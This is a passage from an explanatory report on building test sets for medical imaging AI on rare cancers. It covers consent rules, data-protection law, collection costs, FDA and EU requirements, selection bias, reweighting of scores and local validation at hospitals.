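Asking for consent reduces the number of cases and can change which patients remain. *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 17 studies with about 161,600 eligible patients, 67% of whom agreed to the use of their records. Patients who agreed differed from those who did not in traits such as age, sex and health, but the direction of the differences varied between studies. Testers therefore can't correct a score by assuming that, for example, older patients will always be missing.

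At that rate, the imaginary collection of 285 cases from 30 hospitals would need about seven years of records instead of 4.75.

The loss can be much larger when patients are very ill. *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network* (Tu, Willison and colleagues, 2004) reports what happened when a stroke registry asked hospital patients for written consent. Only 39% of eligible patients took part in the first phase and 51% in the second. About 7% of participants died in hospital, compared with 22% of those who did not take part. Stroke is an extreme case because it can leave a patient unable to speak within minutes. Most cancer patients can respond to a consent request soon after diagnosis, but a search of 20-year-old records would find many who no longer can.

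Whether a collection can include scans of patients who have died depends partly on the organisers' own rules. The Common Rule and the GDPR cover only living people, although national laws in Europe may protect the dead. HIPAA protects a person's records for 50 years after death but has a separate provision for using those records in research. An organiser who requires consent from every patient may therefore exclude scans of dead patients that the law would allow.

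Suppose 100 patients had a rare cancer and half of them have died. The patients who died had larger tumours, and a model finds 94% of those tumours, compared with 82% of the tumours in the living patients. Suppose also that 60% of living patients would agree to the use of their scans if asked, and that 4% would opt out if their scans were included by default.

| Rule | Cases | Expected sensitivity | Margin of error |
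|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver for everyone | 100 | 88% | 6 points |
| Opt-out for living patients | 98 | 88% | 6 points |
| Consent from living patients, dead patients included | 80 | 90% | 7 points |
| Consent from every patient | 30 | 82% | 14 points |

Requiring consent from everyone makes the model look worse here because the remaining patients had smaller tumours. With another model or cancer, the same requirement could make the model look better. Either way, the smaller sample leaves a margin of 14 points, which is too wide for most decisions. An opt-out changes little as long as few people use it.

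The number of patients who opt out can rise quickly if people lose trust. About one patient in 20 in England has opted out of having their health records used for research and planning. More than a million did so in one month in 2021, during a dispute over plans to collect family doctors' records. Misek and colleagues acknowledge that opt-outs may make European datasets less representative. Even a few refusals matter for a very rare cancer, since two refusals among ten patients remove a fifth of the cases.

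### Should patients decide?

One argument for asking patients is that they may object to a use of their records even if nobody ever identifies them, and a waiver takes away their chance to refuse. The ethics board that grants the waiver doesn't include the affected patients, and the hospital that benefits from the research may have appointed it. An opt-out is not much better if nobody hears about it. The argument is strongest when a company will make money from the result, because patients were scanned for their own treatment and get no share of the profit.

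Supporters of waivers and opt-outs point to future patients. A test on old scans doesn't change anyone's treatment, but a model that misses a rare cancer could harm every later patient who has it. If requiring consent leaves a test with 30 cases instead of 100, hospitals may use the model without finding out that it fails. Pink Sheet's *European Health Data Space Talks Falter Over Opt-Out Issue* reports that disagreement over opt-outs blocked what negotiators had expected to be the final talks. It also reports a related argument from the drug industry, which warned against hasty compromises that could make EU research less competitive.

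Surveys suggest that most patients with rare diseases would agree to share their data if asked. Courbier, Dimond and Bros-Facer (2019) surveyed about 2,000 patients and relatives for *Share and protect our health data*. Respondents clearly supported sharing data for research, however severe the disease, but they wanted to know how the data would be used and to have control over that use. Many joined the survey through patient organisations, so they may be keener on research than the average patient. The survey also covered rare diseases in general, not just cancers.

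This result supports both waiving consent and asking for it. If nearly everyone would agree, a waiver overrides few people's wishes, and Emory's guidance lists whether patients would generally object among the points for boards to consider. But asking the patients who are alive and easy to reach would also lose few cases. For a rare cancer, a reasonable compromise is to write to those patients individually, explain any company's role, give them time to opt out, and seek a waiver for the rest. The letters cost little because there are so few patients, and the waiver keeps cases in the test set that would be lost if every patient had to consent.

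Current rules give patients little say over commercial use. The Common Rule requires consent forms, when appropriate, to mention that a company may profit from tissue or blood samples, but it has no such requirement for scans. HIPAA generally requires a hospital to get a patient's authorisation before selling identifiable records, unless the sale is for research and the hospital charges only its costs. It doesn't restrict the sale of de-identified scans. The EHDS lets companies apply for data and develop products with them, but bans uses such as advertising and decisions about insurance.

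A rule that treated academic and commercial tests differently would be hard to apply. The Japanese researchers work at a public cancer centre, but they built their model on a Fujifilm platform whose prototype came from a joint research project with the company. An honest notice to patients should therefore identify the companies involved and who will own the model.

### Withdrawal after the test set is locked

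A patient's scan is easier to withdraw from a test set than from a training set, because the model hasn't learned from the test scans. The testers can delete the image and recalculate the score, but only if someone kept a key linking the scan to the patient. Full anonymisation removes that key, which protects patients better but makes withdrawal impossible.

Removing a patient who withdraws consent usually changes the score only slightly. The Japanese model found 66 of 71 thymic carcinomas, or 93.0%. If one patient withdrew, the score would become 66 of 70 (94.3%) if the model had missed that patient's tumour, or 65 of 70 (92.9%) if it had found it. But anyone comparing the old and new counts could work out whether the model had found that patient's tumour, so it is safer to wait until several patients have withdrawn before publishing a new version of the test set.

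Each version of the test set needs a number and a date, because a fair comparison of two models requires the same patients. If the testers saved each case's result, they can recalculate an older model's score without running the model again. They should tell patients from the start that published averages will remain even if a patient withdraws. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, and researchers can refuse to erase data if doing so would seriously impair the study, though one deletion from a test set of 285 would rarely do that.

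The EHDS does more to keep test sets stable, because an opt-out doesn't affect permits issued earlier. Testers can therefore keep using a locked set until their permit ends. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once, by up to ten more. The data access body must delete the data within six months of the permit's expiry, but it can store the formula for recreating the dataset if the testers ask. A set recreated under a new permit would normally leave out everyone who had opted out in the meantime, so testers who want to compare models over a longer period should rerun the older ones on the new set.

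### Sending scans to another country

A hospital that sends identifiable or pseudonymised scans out of the EU must meet the GDPR's conditions for transfers. It can rely on an official decision that the other country protects data adequately, or on safeguards such as standard contract clauses. EU countries may add further limits on transfers of data that testers obtain through the EHDS.

Scans of a rare cancer may face special rules even after names are removed. The EHDS regulation treats some non-personal data as highly sensitive when they go abroad, because someone might still work out whose they are. The reasons it lists include small patient numbers and geographic scatter, both typical of rare-cancer collections.

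Testers outside the EU may also be unable to apply for the data. Under the EHDS, they can apply only if their country has joined the EU's data-sharing network or gives EU applicants access on comparable terms. The provision that lets countries join doesn't apply until 26 March 2035, although the Commission can recognise comparable access before then. Until it does, an American or Japanese team could work with a European hospital under national law and send the model there instead of moving the scans.

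## What does a collection cost, and who has reason to pay?

Most of the cost of a rare-cancer collection comes from getting each hospital to take part. A hospital that supplies ten scans needs much the same ethics review, contract and IT work as one that supplies a hundred. Testers can therefore save a lot of money by using a few large centres, but they then learn less about how the AI performs at other hospitals. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for more hospitals, and US and EU rules don't set a minimum number of rare cases.

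### How long the work takes

Published accounts of this work give more information about time than about money. RSNA organisers allow about 12 months for a whole competition, and local approvals can take several of those months. Kitamura and colleagues found that approvals often go faster when hospitals share contracts and ethics documents with each other.

The organisers don't report how long a reader spends on each scan, but they label a small sample themselves and time it before settling on a labelling scheme. People testing AI on a rare cancer could do the same. The organisers have rewarded readers by listing them as group authors on the paper that describes the dataset. This can keep labelling out of the budget, but the time still comes from the readers or their employers.

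The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and Oak Ridge National Laboratory spent about a year, from 2022 to 2023, moving about a million image files from a clinical system into a research archive. Knight, Danciu and colleagues (2024) describe in *VISION* what slowed the transfer. The project started with chest X-rays from one VA site, chosen partly because an imaging expert there could help, and later added abdominal MRI scans.

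Extracting 40 examinations from the clinical system took nine hours, or 13.5 minutes each. Extraction was slower during business hours, when doctors were using the same system. A batch of ten took only somewhat less time, and someone had to intervene, so a hospital with few cases may not save much work. After the files arrived, the laboratory's software could process about 157 files a second, or a million in under two hours, so faster computers at the laboratory would have made little difference.

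At the same rate, extracting 285 examinations would take about 64 hours. That isn't long for a whole project, but people also have to prepare and check every batch. At the VA, at least three people took part in agreeing on the size of a batch, choosing the examinations and sending the list to the site's administrator.

Identifiers caused more trouble. Hospitals change how they number examinations, for example by adding letters to the front, and moving data to a new system can break the link between an image and its report. The team spent many hours comparing what the VA meant to send with what arrived. Knight and colleagues warn that bad labels and inconsistent identifiers can take months to sort out before research begins.

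Some old files also lacked the four-character code that marks a file as DICOM, the standard format for medical images, so a simple check for this code would have rejected usable scans. This matters especially for rare cancers, because testers may need decades of records to find enough cases.

The team also learned that counting files was a poor way to check a delivery, because a chest X-ray examination has seven or eight files on average, while an MRI examination can have 200 to 1,600. The team began sending a list of contents with each batch, but the earlier batches had none. Testers should ask every hospital for such a list from the start. The list also helps them notice scans that the hospital should not have sent, which could breach the terms of the ethics approval.

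Neither account gives a price. Knight and colleagues left costs out of the pilot and planned to study them next. EUCAIM's €18 million of EU funding comes to about €170 for each of its 107,000 patients, but that isn't the cost of collecting a new case, because the platform links collections that institutions already hold.

### An illustrative budget

Every price in this budget is an assumption. The 285 cases are the target calculated earlier for 30 hospitals.

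| Item | Assumed price | 30 hospitals | 3 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | $3,000 per hospital | $90,000 | $9,000 |
| Contracts | $5,000 per hospital | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| Case finding | $5,000 per hospital | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| Setting up retrieval and de-identification | $5,000 per hospital | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| Local management | $2,000 per hospital | $60,000 | $6,000 |
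| Retrieval and privacy checks | $75 per case | $21,375 | $21,375 |
| Tumour outlines | $150 per case | $42,750 | $42,750 |
| Review of pathology slides | $50 per case | $14,250 | $14,250 |
| Storage and central management | $25 per case | $7,125 | $7,125 |
| **Total** | | **$685,500** | **$145,500** |

The price of the outlines is based on three readers who each spend 20 minutes on a scan and earn $150 an hour. The budget doesn't include healthy controls. Adding 285 at the same $300 each would cost another $85,500.

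With 30 hospitals at $20,000 each, per-hospital costs make up 88% of the total. At $5,000 each, they would still make up 64%. Cheaper labelling, through better software or unpaid readers, would hardly change the total.

The three-hospital collection costs about a fifth as much for the same number of scans. But with the correlation assumed earlier (0.05), its 285 cases carry only as much information as 50 independent ones. Its margin of error for a sensitivity of 85% is about ten percentage points, compared with five for the 30-hospital collection. Adding more cases from the same three hospitals could not bring that margin below nine points.

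If testers insist on a margin of five points, the cheapest number of hospitals is neither three nor 30:

| Hospitals | Cases needed | Years of records | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 538 | 18 | $461,400 |
| 20 | 366 | 9 | $509,800 |
| 30 | 277 | 4.6 | $683,100 |
| 50 | 232 | 2.3 | $1,069,600 |

With fewer than 15 hospitals, the cost rises again because testers need many more cases. Ten hospitals would cost about $3 million, even if they had over 9,000 cases in total. The estimated cost is lowest with 15 hospitals, but they would need to supply 18 years of records, including many scans from outdated machines. Using 20 hospitals may be better, since it would add about $48,000 but halve the years of records needed.

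### Making each hospital cheaper

The Japanese study of mediastinal tumours avoided most of the per-hospital costs because the Tokyo centre already held the referring hospitals' scans. At the prices assumed here, collecting the 164 external test scans this way would cost $69,200, while recruiting the 121 hospitals one by one would cost about $2.5 million. Testers who can accept a test set of referred patients should therefore ask referral centres for outside scans before approaching the hospitals that made them.

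They can also collect scans of several cancers at once. Suppose 30 hospitals each search for five rare cancers. Each hospital repeats the $5,000 case search for every cancer but incurs the other $15,000 only once. This lowers the cost per cancer from $685,500 to $325,500. Individual testers seldom need scans of all five cancers, so a shared collection usually needs an organiser with wider interests, such as a public funder or a professional society.

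### Who benefits from the test

At an incidence of 0.5 per 100,000, about 1,700 people in the United States get the imaginary cancer each year. If a company sold a tool for this cancer alone and earned $50 from every patient, its revenue would be $85,000 a year. The 30-hospital test would use up eight years of that revenue, before any spending on development or sales.

In the United States, the Humanitarian Device Exemption lets devices for very small groups of patients reach the market with less proof of effectiveness. It would rarely help here, because section 814.102 of the federal regulations limits a diagnostic device to 8,000 patients examined a year, however few of them have the disease. Software that reads every chest CT would soon exceed that limit.

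A company that sells a general tool has a larger market but little to gain from testing it on one rare cancer, because even a big improvement on that cancer would hardly change the average accuracy that hospitals compare. A bad result could also hurt the company. The FDA warns that poor performance in a subgroup may make a device unsafe for those patients and affect the scope of its intended use.

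Companies still have some reasons to test their products on rare cancers. A missed cancer can lead to a lawsuit or damage a product's reputation, and a company with a strong result can advertise it. But these reasons are weakest for the rarest cancers, because each hospital sees so few cases that it may never notice a pattern of misses.

Hospitals that supply scans pay for staff time and put extra load on the systems their doctors use, and they usually earn nothing from the result. They learn whether the model is safe to use, but so does every hospital that reads the published results. If 300 hospitals were considering the same model and shared the $685,500 equally, each would pay $2,285, but each would save money by waiting for the others to pay. A purchasing group could solve this by collecting the money from all its members, or by making a rare-cancer test a condition of buying the model.

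Public funders have a better reason to pay because they can count the benefit to all patients. The illustrative test costs about $400 for each American diagnosed with the cancer in one year, and later models can use the same locked scans. Public money already supports MIDRC and EUCAIM, and the Veterans Health Administration supported the VA project. A funder could recover part of the cost by charging companies for each test. If ten developers tested their models on the same collection, each would need to pay $68,550.

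### What the FDA asks for

A regulator can change these incentives by requiring evidence before a product goes on sale. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends test data that represent the patients a device is meant for. It considers reliance on a single site "generally not appropriate" for showing this, and gives "at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites (or health care systems)" as an example of what may be appropriate. In general, these sites should not have supplied data for developing the model.

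If its hospitals are in different parts of the United States, the three-hospital collection in the budget could therefore match the FDA's example and still have a margin of error of ten points. Three sites is not a legal minimum, and the FDA may ask for more when the risk is higher, but a company that wants to save money has reason to aim for three.

The draft also recommends planning subgroup analyses in advance, generally by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and the equipment that acquired the data. A subgroup needs enough patients for a statistically powered result only when the company makes a specific claim about it. Otherwise, the FDA asks the company to try to include "reasonable numbers of patients for each subgroup", but doesn't define "reasonable".

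Companies have less incentive to test their software on rare cancers if they can make a broader claim. A company that claims its software detects thymic carcinoma needs to test it on enough cases of that cancer to support the claim statistically. If it claims only that the software detects chest tumours, a handful of thymic carcinomas may be enough, even though doctors will use the software on patients who have that cancer.

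Some of the FDA's other recommendations could make a rare-cancer test more expensive:

- **American scans.** The FDA expects companies to explain how patients and medical practice abroad compare with those in the United States, and AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices. A company might therefore be unable to rely on the Japanese test set alone.
- **Independent readers.** The FDA recommends that people who label scans work without seeing each other's decisions. The Japanese radiologists reviewed an outline that someone else had already drawn.
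- **Reader studies.** For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence typically comes from comparing doctors' performance with and without it. If ten doctors read 285 cancers and 285 controls both ways, they make 11,400 readings. At five minutes each and $150 an hour, that costs $142,500, almost as much as the whole three-hospital collection.

Companies can ask the FDA for feedback on a planned test before they submit an application. This is especially worthwhile for a rare cancer, because a company that later learns its test needed another scanner make or more American patients might have to recruit hospitals again.

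### The guidance is still a draft

The FDA had not finalised the guidance by early October 2026. Its web page *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* puts the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency will publish "as resources permit", rather than on its A-list of priorities. During 2026, Michelle Tarver, director of the FDA's device centre, said that the agency was reviewing comments on the draft, according to MedTech Dive (2026).

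On 1 October, the FDA moved the final guidance up to its list of top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The list is a plan, and the FDA is accepting comments on it until 30 November. Even the final guidance won't be binding, so companies will be able to use another approach if it complies with the law.

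The usual route to the US market also limits what the FDA learns about rare cancers. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 authorised AI devices, most of which came through the 510(k) process. In this process, a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If the older device wasn't tested separately on a rare cancer, the comparison gives the company little reason to run such a test.

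Regulation before sale could become even lighter. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA has considered exempting several types of radiology AI from the 510(k) process. Congress has also asked the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after sale. Monitoring would help with common diseases, but a hospital with two usable cases of a rare cancer a year would need five years to collect ten. Unless hospitals pool their results, monitoring can't replace a test on a dedicated collection.

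### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's data rules for high-risk AI will be binding. Medical imaging software generally counts as high-risk because an independent body has to assess it under the medical device rules. Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the system will be used on, and reflect the places and settings of use as far as the system's purpose requires. Developers have to identify gaps in the data and work out how to address them.

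The Act sets no minimum number of hospitals, scanners or rare cases. A developer could argue that a dataset with three thymic carcinomas is "sufficiently representative" of all chest tumours, since it contains them in the proportion in which they naturally occur. An assessor could reply that three cases are too few to show whether the system works for patients with this cancer. The duty to identify gaps supports the assessor's view, but doesn't necessarily require the developer to collect more scans.

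These requirements don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed that the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices, so developers of imaging AI may end up with different rules.

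### What companies disclose about their tests

A hospital often can't tell from public documents where a company tested its product. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 medical AI devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. The summaries gave the number of test sites for only 41 devices. Four of these had one site and eight had two, so 29 of the 130 (22%) had a public record of testing at three or more sites. Only 17 of the 130 summaries reported considering performance in demographic subgroups.

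The review covers all kinds of medical AI, not just imaging, and the number of authorised devices has since grown about elevenfold. A newer review, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), suggests that disclosure remained poor. It covered 692 devices authorised up to 2023 and found that 3.6% of the public summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity, and that 82% didn't give patients' ages. Neither review measured how often companies report results for a rare cancer, but a summary that omits patients' ages is unlikely to include such results.

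The FDA can see confidential data that the public summary leaves out, so a test missing from the summary may still have been done. The draft guidance includes a sample "model card", a short standard description of a model and the evidence for it, but companies don't have to use one. Before buying a model, a hospital can ask the company how many cases of the rare cancer it tested, how many hospitals and scanner makes they came from, and how many the model missed.

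## Which patients does the finished test set represent?

A test set represents only the patients whom doctors scanned, diagnosed and recorded well enough for testers to find. For a rare cancer, these patients can differ a lot from the people hospitals will use the model on. Testers can adjust the results mathematically for some of these differences, but not for patients who never entered the set.

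### From a tumour to a test case

A 60-year-old woman with a 2 cm thymoma, for example, has to pass six stages to enter a collection like the Japanese one, and each stage removes other patients.

| Stage | Who drops out |
|---|---|
| Having symptoms | People with small or slow-growing tumours that they never notice |
| Being scanned | People with poor access to a scanner, and those who die first |
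| Being diagnosed | People whose tumour the radiologist overlooks |
| Being referred | Patients treated locally, or too ill to travel |
| Having a confirmed diagnosis | Patients too frail for a biopsy, or whose doctors only watch the lesion |
| Having a usable scan | Patients who moved during the scan, or whose images are lost |

A consent requirement can remove still more patients. A patient can also skip the first stage if a scan done for another reason shows the tumour.

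Bhamani, Khaw and colleagues (2026) report numbers for several of these stages in *Conservative management of < 3cm anterior mediastinal lesions in lung cancer screening*. Their study, SUMMIT, offered low-dose CT to current and former smokers aged 55 to 77 in London, whether or not they had symptoms.

| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Scanned | 12,961 |
| Had a lesion in the anterior mediastinum | 91 |
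| Referred to specialists for it | 32 |
| Had it surgically removed | 16 |
| Had a thymoma | 8 |

A test set limited to lesions with proof from pathology could have included at most 16 of the 91. Ten of those 16 measured at least 3 cm on the first scan, compared with 29 of all 91, so the requirement would have roughly doubled the share of larger lesions. Much of this difference comes from the study's rules, under which doctors referred larger lesions at once and watched most smaller ones for growth. This approach left most small lesions without a proven label, though it seems to have been safe for the patients. None of those the study had not referred was diagnosed with a thymic cancer over a median of about five and a half years.

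Cancers that nobody diagnoses can't enter a test set, although they are the ones a detection model should find. SUMMIT's radiologists initially reported lesions in 98 people. In 15 of them, the lesion was already visible on the first scan, but the radiologists first reported it on a follow-up scan, even though they were required to comment on the mediastinum every time. Those 15 lesions were found only because the people returned for another scan.

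Suppose 100 people each have a tumour visible on CT, and radiologists notice 85 of the tumours. A model finds 95% of those 85 and half of the 15 that the radiologists missed. Its true sensitivity is 88%, but testers who can collect only the diagnosed cases will measure 95%. As a second reader, the model helps only with the seven or eight missed tumours that it finds. The test set includes these only if testers trace earlier scans of patients who were diagnosed later.

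### Whom the Japanese test set represents

Every patient in the Japanese study was seen at the same specialist centre, and Takemura and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the selection. Referral bias can make a test harder, because local hospitals may keep simple cases and send on the difficult ones, or easier, because another doctor has usually spotted the tumour already.

The mix of tumours suggests that referral affected which patients were in the test set. Thymic carcinoma was about twice as common in the test set as in the training set (43% against 21%), and Takemura and colleagues don't explain why. One possible explanation is that hospitals that rarely refer patients to Tokyo treat ordinary thymomas themselves and refer the more aggressive cancers.

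Thymic carcinomas made up 49% of the thymomas and thymic carcinomas in the test set (71 of 145). The review *Thymoma* gives an incidence of 0.13 to 0.26 thymomas per 100,000 people a year. The average incidence of thymic carcinoma given earlier is about 0.07 per 100,000, which would make carcinomas 22–36% of the two combined. This comparison is rough because the incidence figures come from different sources and periods. The contrast with screening is clearer, as SUMMIT reported eight thymomas and no thymic carcinomas. If carcinomas made up 49% there too, that result would occur only about once in 200 times.

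The mix of tumor types has little effect on this model's detection rate, because the model found thymic carcinomas almost as often as thymomas. Excluding 17% of the patients is a greater concern, because some were excluded for poor images, on which a model may be most likely to fail.

The results therefore apply best to patients with a known tumour and a good CT scan at a large cancer centre. Takemura and colleagues propose using the AI for planning surgery or radiotherapy, where patients would be similar to this group, but also for screening, where they would be much less similar.

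### Reweighting the scores

If testers know how the target patients differ from the test set, they can recalculate the average. They multiply each group's score by that group's share of the target population, then add up the results. Here are the Japanese scores by tumour size, with an assumed mix for a screening programme:

| Tumour size | Dice score | Detection rate (stricter threshold) | Share of test set | Assumed share in screening |
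|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 8 cm | 0.86 | 90% | 41% | 10% |
| 5–8 cm | 0.80 | 84% | 35% | 30% |
| Under 5 cm | 0.77 | 84% | 24% | 60% |

At the study's own mix, the average Dice score is about 0.82. At the screening mix it is

0.10 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.77 = 0.79

The detection rate falls from 87% to 85%. Both changes are small, so the difference in size alone is not a strong reason to distrust the model in screening.

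The assumed mix may still include too many large tumours. Of SUMMIT's eight thymomas, five measured under 5 cm and three measured between 5 and 8 cm. SUMMIT's measurements also include the tumour's height, whereas the Japanese researchers measured only across the horizontal slice, so more of the eight might count as small by their method. In *Histogram analysis based on unenhanced CT for identifying thymoma and lymphoma*, a study of lesions found by chance, 87 thymomas had an average maximum diameter of 2.65 cm.

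Reweighting also makes the result less precise. The 39 small tumours now carry 60% of the weight, so the 164 cases provide about as much information as 91 equally weighted ones. The margin of error for the Dice score grows from about 0.02 to 0.03.

Weighting cannot correct for a group missing from the test set, because there is no score to multiply by the group's share. Suppose 20% of the target patients belong to a missing group, and the average Dice score for everyone else is 0.79. The overall average could be anything from 0.63, if the model fails completely on the missing group, to 0.83, if it outlines all of that group's tumours perfectly. Collecting more scans from the other 80% would hardly narrow that range.

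A test set can also include a broad group of patients but lack a narrower group within it. Four of SUMMIT's eight thymomas measured under 3 cm, and the smallest was about 1 cm. Takemura and colleagues don't report how many of their 39 small tumours were about 1 cm. Applying the score of 0.77 to a 1 cm tumour assumes that the model outlines it as well as it outlines a 4 cm one. Weighting by size also treats a faint tumour that radiologists overlooked like an obvious one of the same diameter.

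*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) describes a finer method than sorting patients into a few bands. A generative model learns what typical patient data look like, then scores how closely each patient at an outside hospital resembles the target population. In every comparison, prediction errors increased as similarity to the target population decreased. A poor result at another hospital may therefore come partly from patients whom one's own hospital seldom sees. But this method also needs some similar patients.

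### Putting the real prevalence back

Suppose testers run a model with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity on the imaginary collection of 285 cancers and 285 controls. It flags about 242 cancers and 14 controls, so 94% of the flagged scans show cancer. This is the precision, which doctors usually call the positive predictive value (PPV). The PPV here doesn't apply to real patients, because it depends on the testers' decision to collect one control per cancer.

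To get a useful value, testers have to put in the real prevalence:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

SUMMIT found eight thymomas among 12,961 people, a prevalence of about 0.06%. At that rate, about 62 of every 100,000 people would have a thymoma. The model would find about 52 of them and raise nearly 5,000 false alarms, so its PPV would be about 1% rather than 94%.

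The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new population, but they may not. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested one product on 940 patients at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. Across the hospitals, the share of patients with a visible lung nodule or mass ranged from 4.0% to 18.8%, and the PPV for that finding ranged from 13% to 69%.

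With the product's overall sensitivity of 77% and specificity of 89%, those differences in prevalence alone would give PPVs from 23% to 62%. Prevalence therefore explains most of the spread, but sensitivity (58–83%) and specificity (83–94%) also varied. A hospital that puts its own prevalence into the formula will get a better estimate than one that copies the published PPV, but it still needs to check the specificity on its own patients.

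### Consecutive patients or hand-picked hard cases?

Testers disagree about whether to take consecutive patients, meaning every eligible patient from a given period, or to look for hard cases. Taking consecutive patients prevents anyone from choosing scans that make the model look good or bad.

Even a consecutive sample has passed through some of the selection stages. Basar and colleagues included consecutive patients only if they had both a chest X-ray and a CT scan within two weeks, or within two days for conditions that change quickly. They also excluded 68 patients with incomplete or inadequate images. Doctors tend to order a CT scan when they suspect something, so the patients included were probably sicker than the average person having a chest X-ray. The researchers call this verification and spectrum bias and warn against applying their PPVs to routine X-ray patients.

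For a rare cancer, the bigger problem is the number of scans. At SUMMIT's rate, finding 100 thymomas would mean scanning about 162,000 people.

Deliberately selecting hard scans allows a far smaller test set, but the score then depends on which scans the selectors consider hard. A model that fails on half of the chosen scans might fail on 1% of real patients or on 10%. Scans that are hard for radiologists also aren't necessarily hard for a model, or vice versa.

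Testers can use both methods if they report the results separately. The consecutive part shows how common each kind of hard case is, and the selected part shows how often the model misses it. If 4% of consecutive patients have one small, isolated abnormality, and the model misses half of the selected cases of this kind, it will miss about two such patients in every 100 examined. For a very rare cancer, testers have to get the frequency from a cancer registry instead, because the consecutive part may contain no cases.

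### Should every hospital run its own test?

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that one good external test doesn't show that a model will work in the next hospital, because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* and want each hospital to test a model on its own past data before using it, then repeat the test regularly. A hospital can also run the model in "silent mode", where it processes current patients' data but doctors don't see the output.

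The argument is strongest for models that use information about how a hospital works, such as those that predict which patients will be readmitted. An imaging model has a better chance of working in different cities because a tumour looks much the same in each, although scanners, protocols and the mix of patients still differ.

*The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to make local testing practical at a community health system in Ontario. The researchers tested a commercial model that labels chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. They used 410 images, about 1% of the roughly 40,000 examinations the health system performs each year. The set combined both kinds of sampling, with the 250 most recent X-rays and 160 chosen for a particular difficulty.

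| Images | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Developer's own test | 95.9% |
| 250 most recent X-rays | 75.2% (66.8–82.4%) |
| 40 with critical findings | 52.5% (36–69%) |
| 20 with unusual findings | 50% (27–73%) |
| 20 with a single finding | 50% (27–73%) |

The model's specificity on the recent X-rays was 82.9%, compared with the developer's figure of 93.4%. A radiologist who reviewed examples of its errors also found that it had missed an obvious case of air in the mediastinum, which can be a surgical emergency. Three other models, trained on public data, missed the same case.

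Some of the drop may come from a difference in the task. The commercial model is designed to detect ten kinds of abnormality in the lungs, their lining and the mediastinum, but the researchers labelled an image abnormal on the basis of the whole radiology report. Their search terms for unusual findings included bullets, mastectomies and a bone disease called avascular necrosis. A model that misses these may be working as designed, but a hospital that wants to sort normal X-rays from abnormal ones still needs to know that it misses them. The results also come from a single health system and were reported in a preprint.

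Sanayei and colleagues estimate that radiologists could collect over 80% of the images within six months by flagging suitable cases as they come up. The 1% figure isn't a general rule, because the number of images a test needs doesn't depend on the size of the hospital. At the same rate, a hospital with 10,000 examinations a year would need about four years to gather 400 images.

### Newer evidence on local differences

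Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that when a model fails at a new hospital, the cause is often its cut-off. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two models on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them at Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi (*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*). At Stanford, one model still ranked patients with oedema (fluid in the lungs) above others fairly well, with an AUC over 0.82. But at the original cut-off, its sensitivity fell from 42% to 0.8%, or one of 121 cases.

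A hospital could notice a failure this large with very few scans. If the sensitivity were still 42%, the model would miss all of ten cases only about 0.4% of the time. Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that influenced a model, could reveal its mistakes without local labels. The heatmaps added almost no information beyond the model's confidence score.

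Equipment can have a similar effect. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* tested three AI systems on images from GE and Philips machines. Applying cut-offs set on GE images to Philips images raised the false-positive rate by 63%, 436% and 442%. Doing the reverse reduced cancer detection by 13–33%. The women screened were similar across the sites, so the researchers don't consider patient differences the main cause.

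A hospital that finds such a problem can't always fix it alone. In *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, Awais and Rehman (2026) expect every hospital to test a model locally, but they treat changing the model as a separate matter. Whether a hospital may adjust a cut-off depends on the product and the hospital's own rules, while retraining almost always requires the vendor and a regulatory review. This is an obstacle for Youssef and colleagues' proposal, which includes fine-tuning the model on data from the silent phase.

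*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on performance measures, advises hospitals to test AI products locally even if they have the CE mark required for sale in the EU. Smaller hospitals may struggle to follow this advice. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), community hospitals lack the funding, physics support and standardised protocols that academic centres have.

Shared software could reduce the work. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform that hospitals can use for federated evaluation. The platform's developers are adding ten example examinations to each package so that a hospital can check whether its copy reproduces the original predictions. This can reveal a faulty installation, but it doesn't measure accuracy on the hospital's own patients.

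### Too few rare cases in one hospital

The main objection to relying on local tests is that a single hospital sees too few rare cancers. At the incidence given above, if 40% of patients have usable scans, a hospital serving a million people would need 10 to 19 years to collect scans of ten thymomas.

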